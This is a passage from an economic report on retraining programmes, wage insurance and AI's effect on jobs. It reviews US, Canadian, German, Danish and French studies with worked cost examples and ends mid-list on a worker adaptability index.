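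Displaced workers also give up more pay than most trainees while they are in class, and they gain less from it. *Training Program Impacts and the Onset of the Great Recession* (Heinrich and Mueser, 2014) reviews the American evidence and reports that training programmes for adults generally raised earnings by $320 to $887 a quarter, but those for displaced workers had little or no effect. In Missouri, displaced workers and TAA participants had been earning $7,000 to $13,000 a quarter a year before they entered a programme, while participants in the WIA programme for adults with long-standing job problems had been earning $3,300 to $4,100.

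In theory, training should be more worthwhile in a recession, when trainees miss out on fewer jobs. Heinrich and Mueser found only limited evidence of this in Missouri. They cite a West German study in which training worked better for people who started it during a downturn, and a Norwegian one in which it worked worse when unemployment was high. Both results make sense, because starting a course when jobs are scarce helps only if employers are hiring again by the time it ends.

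### Retraining at 35 and at 55

A 35-year-old has three decades to earn back the cost of a course, compared with one decade for a 55-year-old. Suppose both take a year-long course that costs $7,500. Without it, each would have been out of work for part of that year and earned $20,000, then earned $30,000 in every later year. The course raises their later pay by 9 percent, or $2,700 a year, until they retire at 65.

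The table discounts future gains at 4 percent a year, the rate D'Amico and Schochet use. It leaves out unemployment benefits, which move money from taxpayers to the worker. In the "fades" rows, the gain shrinks steadily to zero over ten years, roughly as Hyman found.

| | Aged 35 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work after the course | 29 | 9 |
| Lost pay and cost of the course | $27,500 | $27,500 |
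| Value of higher pay if the gain lasts | $45,900 | $20,100 |
| Value of higher pay if it fades | $12,800 | $12,600 |
| Net result if the gain lasts | +$18,400 | −$7,400 |
| Net result if it fades | −$14,700 | −$14,900 |

Without discounting, it takes just over ten years for the extra $2,700 a year to cover the cost. The 35-year-old reaches that point with almost two decades of work left, and the 55-year-old never does. But age makes hardly any difference if the gain fades, because the younger worker then earns nothing extra in the later years. A course that raises pay by 14 percent, like the technical courses that men took in Washington State, would earn even the 55-year-old about $3,700 more than it cost.

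The 55-year-old might also reasonably want to take the course, since TAA would pay for it and replace part of the lost wages, but a course that is worthwhile for the worker can still cost society more than it produces.

The Mathematica results are similar. D'Amico and Schochet calculate that to recover their average loss of $26,837, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. That figure is an average over all ages. With the same loss and retirement at 65, someone who lost a job at 35 would need about $2,000 more a year, and someone who lost one at 55 about $6,000 more.

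Younger participants in that study had caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, while older ones were still behind after four years. Congress had anticipated part of this problem. From 2002, it let some TAA participants aged 50 or over skip training and instead receive wage insurance, a temporary payment that replaced part of the pay they lost by taking a lower-paid job.

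## Which kinds of training raise pay

Since TAA closed to new applicants, displaced US workers who want publicly funded training have mostly had to turn to the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the 2014 law that replaced the WIA. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied about 23 million records of people who used WIOA services between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5 percent of the records include training. Roughly four-fifths come from the public employment service, which mainly helps people look for work.

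Jacobs and Canedy found that WIOA rarely moved people into work that machines were less likely to take over. Among people with usable records, 45 percent returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. Returning may leave them exposed to the next wave of automation, but Huckfeldt's results suggest it is better for their pay than moving to a lower-paying occupation.

### How the researchers scored each worker

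To combine pay and automation risk in one number, Jacobs and Canedy calculated this index for each person:

I = 0.5W − 0.25C − 0.25M

W is the change in pay between the three quarters before the programme and the four quarters after it. C is the change in how much routine mental work, such as processing standard forms, the person's occupation involves. M is the same change for routine manual work, such as repeating one movement on an assembly line. The researchers scaled all three from 0 to 1, so the index runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall change.

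Suppose a cashier becomes a medical assistant. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Before | After | Change | Effect on index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Routine mental work | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Routine manual work | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Index | | | | +0.07 |

A cashier who got the same raise but stayed a cashier would score 0.03, which still counts as a success. Most of the successes came from higher pay. On average, people who trained moved into slightly more routine work, especially manual work. Jacobs and Canedy describe these changes as small improvements. But a positive change in their formula means more routine work, and their average scores add up only if it is read that way.

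The index also makes the programmes look better than they are, because it leaves out people with no recorded earnings afterwards. If 100 people take part, 70 find work and 42 of those have a positive score, the success rate is 60 percent among people with jobs but 42 percent among everyone who took part. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this and point out that the omission may also hide part of older workers' disadvantage. Even among people who found work, 65 percent of those aged 20 to 24 had a positive score, compared with 47 percent of those aged 60 to 64.

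Missing data are an even bigger problem, because only about 1 percent of the records list an occupation both before and after the programme. Judging by the state figures, more than a third of those records come from Mississippi. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, such as older people, but did not correct for the mix of states.

### Apprenticeships and ordinary courses

Jacobs and Canedy also calculated a version of the index using industries instead of occupations. This version covers nearly half of the records. It measures each person's work more crudely but depends much less on one state.

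| Type of training | Records | Positive score, by occupation | Positive score, by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 million | 58% | 48% |
| Occupational skills course | 609,000 | 59% | 57% |
| On-the-job training | 100,000 | 61% | 53% |
| Customised training | 25,000 | 71% | 67% |
| Registered apprenticeship | 13,000 | 71% | 69% |
| Job-readiness course | 2,800 | 73% | 61% |

Job-readiness courses rank first on the occupation measure, but that result is based on fewer than 60 usable records. Apprenticeships and customised training, which providers design for a particular employer, do well on both measures.

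The comparison with people who had no training is unfair, because trainees had earned only about half as much before they entered the programme. People often earn more the year after an unusually bad one, even without training. When Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar people who had not trained, the advantage of training disappeared, and trainees scored 0.009 lower than their matches. Apprentices still scored 0.038 higher than theirs, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

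Registered apprentices have a job from the first day and earn a wage while learning, so they don't go a year without pay or have to look for work at the end. But employers choose their apprentices. Someone who impresses an employer at an interview might have done well without the apprenticeship, and payroll records can't show whether they would have. The apprentices were also younger than other participants, averaging 28 rather than 37, and more of them already had a job. Jacobs and Canedy therefore treat the result as suggestive. It is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a 50-year-old machinist would gain as much, or that an employer would hire one as an apprentice.

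### Training for jobs in a chosen sector

The strongest evidence for training comes from randomised trials of sector-based programmes. Local non-profits usually run these programmes. They pick an industry with well-paid vacancies and ask its employers what skills they need. They then screen applicants, teach them those skills and others such as interview technique, help them find a job in the industry and often stay in touch afterwards. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed four major trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*. The table shows three of them, with a separate row for Per Scholas, one of the four providers in the WorkAdvance trial.

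| Programme | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (all four providers) | 2 to 32 weeks, various sectors | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Per Scholas | 15 weeks, IT | 26% | $28,661 in total over five years |
| Project QUEST | 1 to 3 years, mainly health care | Small loss | 15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | 6 months of classes and a 6-month internship | 38% | 34% in year 5 |

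These figures compare everyone who won a place by lottery, including those who dropped out, with everyone who lost. The fourth trial covered three programmes and found an average gain of 29 percent in the second year, but did not follow people beyond that. One of the three, in Milwaukee, ran courses of only two to eight weeks. An association of employers and unions designed them to meet requests from specific firms.

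The gains lasted much longer than those Hyman found for TAA, and they came mostly from better jobs. In the second and third years, WorkAdvance raised the number of quarters people worked by 5 percent and their earnings by 13 percent. Two years after the lottery, 45 percent of those who won a place had their current or most recent job in the sector the program trained people for, compared with 21 percent of those who did not.

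How much training raises pay depends heavily on the sector. St. Nick's Alliance, another WorkAdvance provider, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up. Its participants were more likely to get jobs in those fields than people who didn't get a place, but they earned no more, because those jobs paid about the same as others. We would expect this from the evidence on industry wage premiums.

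It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the courses and how much from help finding a job. Two of the WorkAdvance providers at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them. They were disappointed with the results and switched to training people first. Later participants did somewhat better, though the difference could be due to chance.

Newer trials have had mixed results. A training programme for manufacturing jobs in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year, but three health-care programmes had no detectable effect on earnings within three years. Katz and colleagues point out that participants in the health-care programmes got little more training than the comparison groups, and that these programmes seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did.

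### Would this work for older factory workers?

The people in these trials had little in common with a machinist who has lost a job after 20 years. Most were low-income adults who were out of work when they applied, and Year Up took only people aged 18 to 24. In the WorkAdvance trial, people who did not get a place averaged $14,636 a year in earnings in the second and third years, so the 13 percent gain was worth $1,965 a year. A machinist who earns $10,000 a year less than before would recover about a fifth of the loss with a gain of that size, or about half with the $4,877 a year that Per Scholas achieved.

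The providers also turned many people away. Depending on the programme, applicants had to read and do maths at the level of a pupil aged about 11 to 16, pass a drug test, or have a high-school diploma. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which tends to filter out less motivated people. Far fewer people enrolled at Per Scholas than applied, according to *How Per Scholas Uses Research-Practice Partnerships to Drive Innovative Program Improvement*, by MDRC, the research organisation that ran the WorkAdvance trial.

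The screening doesn't bias the trials, because it came before the lottery and affected both groups equally. But the results apply only to people who would get through it. If 100 laid-off workers apply and the 20 who get in each gain $4,877 a year, the average gain per applicant is $975. Many former factory workers could probably pass the tests, though, since skilled production work often requires maths.

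Older workers give up less pay during a short course than a long one. The 55-year-old in the earlier example lost $20,000 in wages during a year-long course and would lose about $5,800 during a 15-week one. Per Scholas training cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the comparison group used, which brings the total with lost wages to roughly $10,300. A gain of $1,965 a year would cover that in a little over five years, so the course could pay off even for someone ten years from retirement. The trials don't show whether a 55-year-old would get that gain.

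The programmes also might not work on a large scale. The four trials had 6,465 participants in total, including those who did not get a place, while 3.3 million long-serving American workers lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025. A provider that trains 50 people a year can find 50 employers who trust its judgement, but one that trains 5,000 may have to accept weaker applicants and place trainees in worse jobs.

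Some of the gains may also come at the expense of other job seekers. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which help with finding work pushed other people out of jobs where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. They think this is less of a problem for programmes that train people for growing industries with vacancies. That seems right, but a town that has just lost its main factory may not have one.

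### Why the benefits take years to appear

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined the results of more than 200 studies of training, job-search help and similar programmes from many countries. On average, the programmes had almost no effect soon after people completed them, but a more positive effect after two or three years. Programmes that taught skills produced the largest gains.

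Some delay before training raises pay is to be expected, because people look for work less intensively while they are on a course. Suppose two assemblers lose their jobs on the same day. One finds warehouse work after three months. The other takes a one-year course and then spends three months looking for a job. When the second assembler starts work, the first has already had a year to earn raises and make contacts. Even if the course leads to a better career, the second assembler needs time to catch up. Help with job search, by contrast, can bring a quick benefit that shrinks as people without help find jobs too.

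Project QUEST fits this explanation well. Its participants earned less than the comparison group for two years, while most were still studying, and didn't earn clearly more until the fourth year. Jacobs and Canedy looked at only the first year after people left WIOA, so they may have missed some of the benefit of longer courses.

Card and colleagues also found larger effects for women and the long-term unemployed, and more positive results in recessions. This gives some support to training people when jobs are scarce, although the studies that Heinrich and Mueser reviewed had conflicting results on this. But many of the studies measured whether people had a job, not what it paid. For displaced factory workers, who usually find another job, pay is the more important outcome.

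### Danish workers who retrained after an injury

Much longer retraining can work very well for experienced manual workers, at least in Denmark. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) studied people who could no longer do physically demanding jobs after accidents at work. Some of them took bachelor's degrees that built on what they already knew.

People who choose to take a degree may be unusually capable or determined, so the researchers used a quirk of the Danish admission rules. A trained carpenter can go straight into a degree in construction architecture. A landscape gardener has a similar level of vocational training but would need three more years of high school before starting any degree. If injured carpenters later do better than injured gardeners, compared with how people in each trade normally do, the most likely reason is that more of the carpenters could get a degree.

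The degrees moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, where they earned 25 percent more than before their accidents. In a 2023 version of the paper, Humlum and colleagues calculated that subsidies for this retraining paid for themselves four times over, and that too few people retrained, especially in middle age. In *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato found that retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and that the effect on their partners was equally large.

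This is the best evidence that manual workers can succeed in a completely different kind of job. But an injured carpenter is in a better position than a machinist whose industry has moved abroad, because the building industry still needs people who know how a house fits together, and the degree lets the carpenter use that knowledge at a desk. A laid-off sewing-machine operator may have no similar way to use existing skills. The gain to society is also large partly because the injured workers would otherwise have spent their lives on disability benefits, whereas most displaced workers would otherwise be working and paying tax.

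The Danish results suggest that training should depend on what the worker already knows. A machinist might gain more from a course in programming machine tools than from one in medical billing, if nearby employers are hiring machine-tool programmers.

### What the United States pays for now

The largest recent change in US funding is the Workforce Pell Grant, which started in July 2026. Pell Grants help students from low-income families pay for college and don't have to be repaid. They used to cover mainly traditional degree programmes but can now also pay for job training as short as eight weeks. Jacobs and Canedy put ordinary Pell spending at about $25 billion a year, compared with about $500 million for WIOA training vouchers, so even a small share of Pell money could pay for many short courses.

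Workforce Pell has started slowly. Only 12 states had set up a way for colleges to apply by the end of June (Nadworny, 2026, *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*). By October, five Texas colleges were among the first in the country with approved courses, which include welding, machining, heating and air conditioning, and pharmacy technician training (Dey, 2026, *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training*).

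To qualify, a course must prepare people for well-paid jobs that are in demand. At least 70 percent of its students must finish, and at least 70 percent must find work within six months of finishing. These rules should exclude the worst courses, but they don't show whether a course helps its students. About 70 percent of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving the programme, and most of them had no training. A college can also raise its success rate by admitting people who would find work anyway.

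Workforce Pell may not help many displaced factory workers. The grants typically go to families who earn less than about $50,000 a year, so a machinist whose spouse has a good job may not qualify. They also pay only for the course, so a college would have to find other funding for the careful screening and help finding a job that the successful sector-based programmes provide.

The future of WIOA is uncertain. The Trump administration asked Congress in its 2026 budget proposal to merge WIOA and other training programmes into a single, smaller grant called Make America Skilled Again, and to require states to spend at least a tenth of it on apprenticeships. More apprenticeships would fit the evidence, but a smaller budget would make it harder to pay for more expensive training. WIOA was still the main source of federal training and job-search help in May 2026, according to Jacobs and Canedy.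 Congress was also late in settling the 2027 budget. ACTE's *Senate Releases FY 2027 Education Funding Bill* reports that the Senate's appropriations committee released its bill for labour and education programmes only on 16 November.

In October, four Senate Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would create a "transition wage" for people who are retraining. For someone with a mortgage and no savings, lost wages can be a bigger obstacle than tuition.

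## Wage insurance: paying workers to accept a lower-paid job

Wage insurance tops up workers' pay if they take a worse-paid job. Unlike full-time retraining, it doesn't keep them out of work for months. Congress added a pilot version to TAA in 2002 and made it permanent in 2009. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021.

### What TAA paid

Workers aged 50 or over could claim half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a total of $10,000. They got nothing if the new job paid more than $50,000 a year. (From 2009 to 2011 the limits were $12,000 and $55,000.)

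| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap, per year | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $40,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $45,000 | $33,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| $80,000 | $49,000 | $15,500 | $10,000 |
| $80,000 | $51,000 | $14,500 | Nothing |

A machinist whose pay fell from $45,000 to $33,000 a year would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the first eight months of the second, when the payments would reach the $10,000 cap. A machinist who stayed on $33,000 until 65 would lose $180,000 in pay over 15 years, and the insurance would replace about 6% of that. The average recipient got about $5,600.

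The two years began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out (usually after 26 weeks), whichever came first. Someone who took 18 months to find work could therefore receive payments for at most a year. The state paid the worker directly, and employers generally didn't know who was receiving the money.

### Why a subsidy might shorten the search

Hyman and colleagues explain the incentive with a standard model of job search. An unemployed worker receives occasional job offers and has to decide which to accept. The lowest wage the worker would accept is called the reservation wage, r. In a simple version where the subsidy never runs out, r satisfies:

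s(r) − b + c(λ) = [λβ / (1 − β)] × E[max(s(w) − s(r), 0)]

- s(w) is what a job paying w is worth with the subsidy. It equals w + ½(w₀ − w) if w is below the old wage w₀, and w otherwise.
- b is the unemployment benefit.
- λ is the chance of getting an offer in each period. The worker can raise it by searching harder, at a cost of c(λ).
- β is the value today of a dollar received one period later.
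- E is the average over all the offers the worker might get.

The left side is the cost of turning down a job at r and searching for one more period. The right side is the expected gain from finding something better. Suppose the machinist has an offer of $33,000 and hopes for one of $41,000. Without the subsidy, holding out could bring $8,000 more a year. With the subsidy, the jobs would bring in $39,000 and $43,000, a difference of only $4,000. The subsidy also raises the cost of turning down the first job, so the machinist is more likely to take it.

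The subsidy also gives workers more reason to look for work. If unemployment benefits are worth $20,000 a year, the $33,000 job leaves a worker $13,000 better off without the subsidy and $19,000 better off with it.

Wage insurance could lead people to settle for poor jobs. If another three months of searching would have led to a $38,000 job, the machinist loses $5,000 a year by taking the first offer, and the loss may continue long after the subsidy ends. But long spells without work tend to reduce later pay, so starting sooner could mean a higher starting wage. The model can't show which effect is larger.

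### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Comparing people who received the subsidy with people who didn't would be misleading, because only those who took a pay cut could receive it. Hyman and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Someone laid off at 50 should be almost identical to someone laid off slightly younger, except for being eligible for wage insurance. In its basic form, the equation is:

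y = a₀ + a₁D + a₂(age − 50) + a₃D(age − 50) + u

Here y is an outcome such as having a job two years later, and D is 1 for people who were 50 or over when they lost their job and 0 for everyone else. The terms a₂ and a₃ let the outcome change gradually with age, at different rates on each side of 50. The coefficient a₁ is the jump in the outcome at 50, which is the effect of eligibility.

People who lost their job at 49 could still claim once they turned 50, so the researchers left out anyone who turned 50 between losing the job and the date the outcome was measured, up to a limit of 18 months. They then had to extend the trend among younger workers up to age 50. A different method that kept these people in gave very similar results.

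A bigger problem is that the rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues also looked at workers whose TAA petitions the government had denied, who faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. The study covers 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Of these workers, 28,000 had approved petitions and 48,500 had denied ones. The table shows the jump at age 50, measured two years after the job loss.

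| | Approved petitions | Denied petitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | +16.5 points |
| Earnings, as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | +14.1 points |

Nearly half of the estimated effect comes from the fall in employment among workers with denied petitions, so it matters whether disability rules caused that fall. There is good evidence that they did. The rules loosen again at 55, when wage insurance doesn't change, and employment among workers with approved petitions dropped by a similar amount at that age.

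### Faster returns to similar jobs

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the share of people with a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, mostly because ineligible workers had caught up. Over the four years, workers just too young to qualify earned a total of $68,630, and eligible workers earned $18,260 more than that, not counting the subsidy. About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from spending more time in work.

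| Outcome | Just under 50 | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the next job | 5.9 quarters | −1.0 quarter |
| Total time without a job in four years | 7.2 quarters | −1.3 quarters |
| Found any job within four years | 80% | +1 point* |
| Pay in first full quarter of new job | $7,929 | +$338* |
| Changed industry within four years | 69% | −4 points* |
| Working in a different county after four years | 58% | +1 point* |

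*Not statistically different from zero.

Eligible workers don't seem to have settled for worse jobs. Their new employers were similar in size and age to those of ineligible workers, and their pay grew about as fast. The estimate for starting pay is imprecise, so it could have been about 10 percent lower for eligible workers. But typical pay at employers of the same industry, size and age was similar for the two groups, and the study can rule out a difference of more than 3 percent.

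The study found that eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, although supporters had also hoped that wage insurance would help people move into growing industries by topping up their pay while they learned a new kind of work. Younger workers might respond differently, since they have more time to benefit from a change of industry.

### Are the gains too large?

The employment effect is surprisingly big for a scheme that paid so few people. Hyman and colleagues estimate administrative costs using figures which imply that at most about one in eight eligible workers received a payment. If so, an employment gain of up to 17 percentage points would mean wage insurance got more people into work than it made payments to.

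This is possible, because the prospect of a subsidy could make people search harder and then find a job that pays too much to qualify. About a third of the re-employed workers under 50 found such jobs. Take-up was also probably higher in the main sample, which covers only firms where the researchers expected more workers to use the scheme. With stricter or looser versions of that restriction, the earnings gain ranges from about $12,000 to $22,000. Still, the true effect on a typical eligible worker is probably smaller than the headline figures. A graph of Hyman and colleagues' results shows that among workers with approved petitions alone, the jump in four-year earnings at age 50 was about $10,000.

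The comparison group could also get TAA training, so part of the early employment gain may come from older workers skipping courses. Hyman and colleagues argue that training isn't needed to explain the results, since a model without it produces effects within the study's margin of error. But that model predicts only about half of the estimated fall in time without work, so other factors could explain much of the fall.

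*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, was less favourable. It compared Virginia workers who lost their jobs at 45 to 49 with those who lost them at 50 to 54, 2,030 people in all. The older group returned to work faster, but after three years it earned the same as the younger group or slightly less. The later study is more reliable because employment and earnings after a layoff also decline with age, so comparing five-year age groups can hide a gain at 50.

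### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Canada tested a more generous subsidy in the mid-1990s, with disappointing results. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) describes the randomised trial, which offered the subsidy to half of 8,144 displaced workers in five cities. The subsidy covered 75 percent of the drop in pay, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week, but only for people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks.

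The offer raised the share who found full-time work in that period by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the trial began, people in the subsidy group earned 4.6 percent less than the control group, which suggests some had taken worse jobs than they otherwise would have. They also spent about as long on unemployment benefits as the control group, so the scheme cost the government a net C$1,340 per person.

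Only two in ten people in the subsidy group received any money, mainly because six in ten didn't find a job in time. In focus groups, participants said the subsidy had led them to consider entry-level jobs but hadn't made them search harder or sooner. This fits a lower reservation wage, but not the extra search effort that seems necessary to explain the American results.

From 2003 to 2011, Germany had a national scheme for unemployed people aged 50 and over. It covered half of the gap in take-home pay between the old job and the new one in the first year, and 30 percent in the second. Fewer than 10,000 people had taken part by 2006. Many eligible workers had never heard of the scheme, and they had to apply before starting the new job. It also offered little to low-paid workers, because minimum pay rules limited how far their wages could fall.

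*Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan, 2016) tested whether lack of information was the problem by sending a brochure to randomly chosen eligible men. Awareness rose by about 20 percentage points. Among men aged 50 to 54, the brochure increased subsidy claims but not the number who found work, so the extra money went to men who would have taken those jobs anyway. Among those aged 55 to 59, it raised the chance of finding a job by about 4 percentage points in the medium run. Since most men's knowledge of the scheme didn't change, the experiment is a weak test of the subsidy itself.

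To get the subsidy, American workers didn't have to find a job within 26 weeks or apply before they started one. Hyman and colleagues think this helps explain the better results. More than 40 percent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. The TAA pilot, which had a 26-week deadline, also paid very few people. But a deadline doesn't explain why Canadians offered the subsidy ended up earning less. That result is a good reason to take seriously the risk that workers will take poor jobs, even though the American study found no sign of it.

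### Whether it pays for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance cost the government about $3,100 per eligible worker ($2,970 in subsidies and $149 in administration) and saved it about $10,800. Slightly more than half of the saving came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, and the rest came from tax on the workers' extra earnings.

Wage insurance might save less on benefits outside TAA, because most American workers run out of benefits after 26 weeks, and shortening unemployment beyond that point would save nothing. The extra tax of roughly $5,000 would still cover the cost, unless the true earnings gain were only half as large.

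A national scheme could also keep other job seekers out of work. Suppose a warehouse fills its only vacancy with a 52-year-old who applied early because of the subsidy. If a 45-year-old who would otherwise have got the job stays unemployed, the government gains tax from one worker and loses it from the other. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible for TAA's wage insurance, so any national effect was small. The effect may have been larger in a town where a plant had just closed. If workers over 50 took jobs that their slightly younger former colleagues would have got, the study would count both the older workers' gains and the younger workers' losses as benefits of the scheme.

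Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that employers might also offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would get a subsidy. If an employer cuts an offer from $33,000 to $32,000, a worker with wage insurance loses only $500 a year while the payments last. The employer saves $1,000, and taxpayers cover the other $500.

Voyer argues that such a subsidy can still be worthwhile as compensation, even if it does little to speed up the return to work. The Canadians who received it got an average of 8,705 Canadian dollars over 64 weeks of full-time work, a substantial help to people who had just taken a large pay cut. Judged as compensation, the scheme can succeed without paying for itself, but it has to reach more of the people who lose pay.

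## Who is exposed to AI, and how well placed they are to change jobs

An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most exposed occupations are mainly office jobs, so the next people to need retraining or wage insurance may be secretaries and programmers rather than machinists. High exposure does not necessarily mean job loss, because a secretary who can write letters in half the time may lose the job or may just take on other work.

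The most widely used exposure scores come from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They gave a task 1 point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. If a receptionist had ten equally important tasks, of which four scored 1, four scored 0.5 and two scored 0, the job's exposure would be 60 percent.

Such scores are rough. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the scoring with three newer AI models as judges. Their estimates of average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores also measure what AI could do, which is much more than people use it for. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but in March 2026 economists at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that Claude's use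 at work covered only 33 percent.

### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

Employment has fallen among young Americans in exposed occupations, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first documented this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their newest figures, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), run to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

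About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. For every 1,000 young workers in each group in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, there were about 890 in the exposed occupations and 1,100 in the less exposed ones by June 2026. The gap is 210 out of 1,100, or 19 percent.

Base pay has not fallen in the same way. The drop in employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI instead of working with it. Employment also fell for young people in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice.

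It is less clear how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In the 2025 version, the gap was 16 percent after they accounted for changes in each firm's overall hiring. In the 2026 revision, similar estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on the exact method.

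Rising interest rates are another possible cause. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet which found that job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Interest rates may well explain why the decline began, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

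### Why unemployment has hardly changed

The difference in unemployment between the workers most and least exposed to AI has barely changed since ChatGPT came out, according to Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare the quarter of workers with the most exposure, as measured by actual use of Claude, with the 30 percent whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage data. McCrory got the same result with newer data in July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent.

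This result is compatible with the payroll data. The survey could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point, and there may be too few missing young workers to cause a rise that large. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. If their share of exposed jobs was similar, a 19 percent shortfall amounts to about 14 missing workers for every 1,000 workers in those jobs. If all of them were unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by 1.4 points, but if half had found other work or gone back to college, it would rise by only 0.7 points.

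The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer can't count as an unemployed programmer. When Massenkoff and McCrory looked at new jobs instead, they found young people's chance of starting one in an exposed occupation was 14 percent lower than in 2022, though the drop was barely statistically significant.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by studying all recent graduates, whatever their last job. In the summer of 2026, their unemployment rate had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. The same was true when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Most of the young people who weren't hired for exposed jobs therefore seem to have found something else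 to do, though it may pay less.

### Denmark, France and one heavy user of AI

Studies in Denmark also disagree. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys on chatbot use to government records. They found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, but this had not changed earnings or hours for individual workers or whole workplaces. Chatbot users were more likely to move into higher-paying occupations, but too few moved to affect average earnings.

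Six months later, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler's *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026) reported different results for Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. Employment at these firms was 6 percent below its earlier trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025, compared with firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which cut hiring rather than laying people off. Employment in exposed occupations was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. The slowdown was clearest among younger and more educated workers, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

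Newer data may partly explain the difference, because the gap nearly doubled after the two-year mark. Small firms also have little weight in an average over all workers. But if small firms tend to adopt AI after a burst of growth, their hiring would have slowed anyway, and the second study's method could wrongly count that slowdown as an effect of AI.

Total employment in Denmark has hardly been affected, which suggests that people who would have joined these firms found work elsewhere. The evidence from France is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. But fewer permanent contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

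These effects may grow as more companies adopt AI. Brookings notes that fewer than a fifth of American firms were using it in early 2026. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily. By August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were working six hours there for every hour employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. But an AI developer is an unusual employer, and an insurance company, for example, may not change in the same way.

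### How to measure adaptive capacity

If AI does displace many people, some will find it much easier than others to change jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure this ability, which they call adaptive capacity, for 356 occupations that cover 95.9 percent of the US workforce. Their index has four components:

- Savings are the typical worker's assets minus unsecured debt such as credit cards. Homes, cars and businesses don't count.
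- Transferable skills depend on how closely an occupation's skills match those that other occupations need.
- Local job options depend on how many jobs there are per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are.
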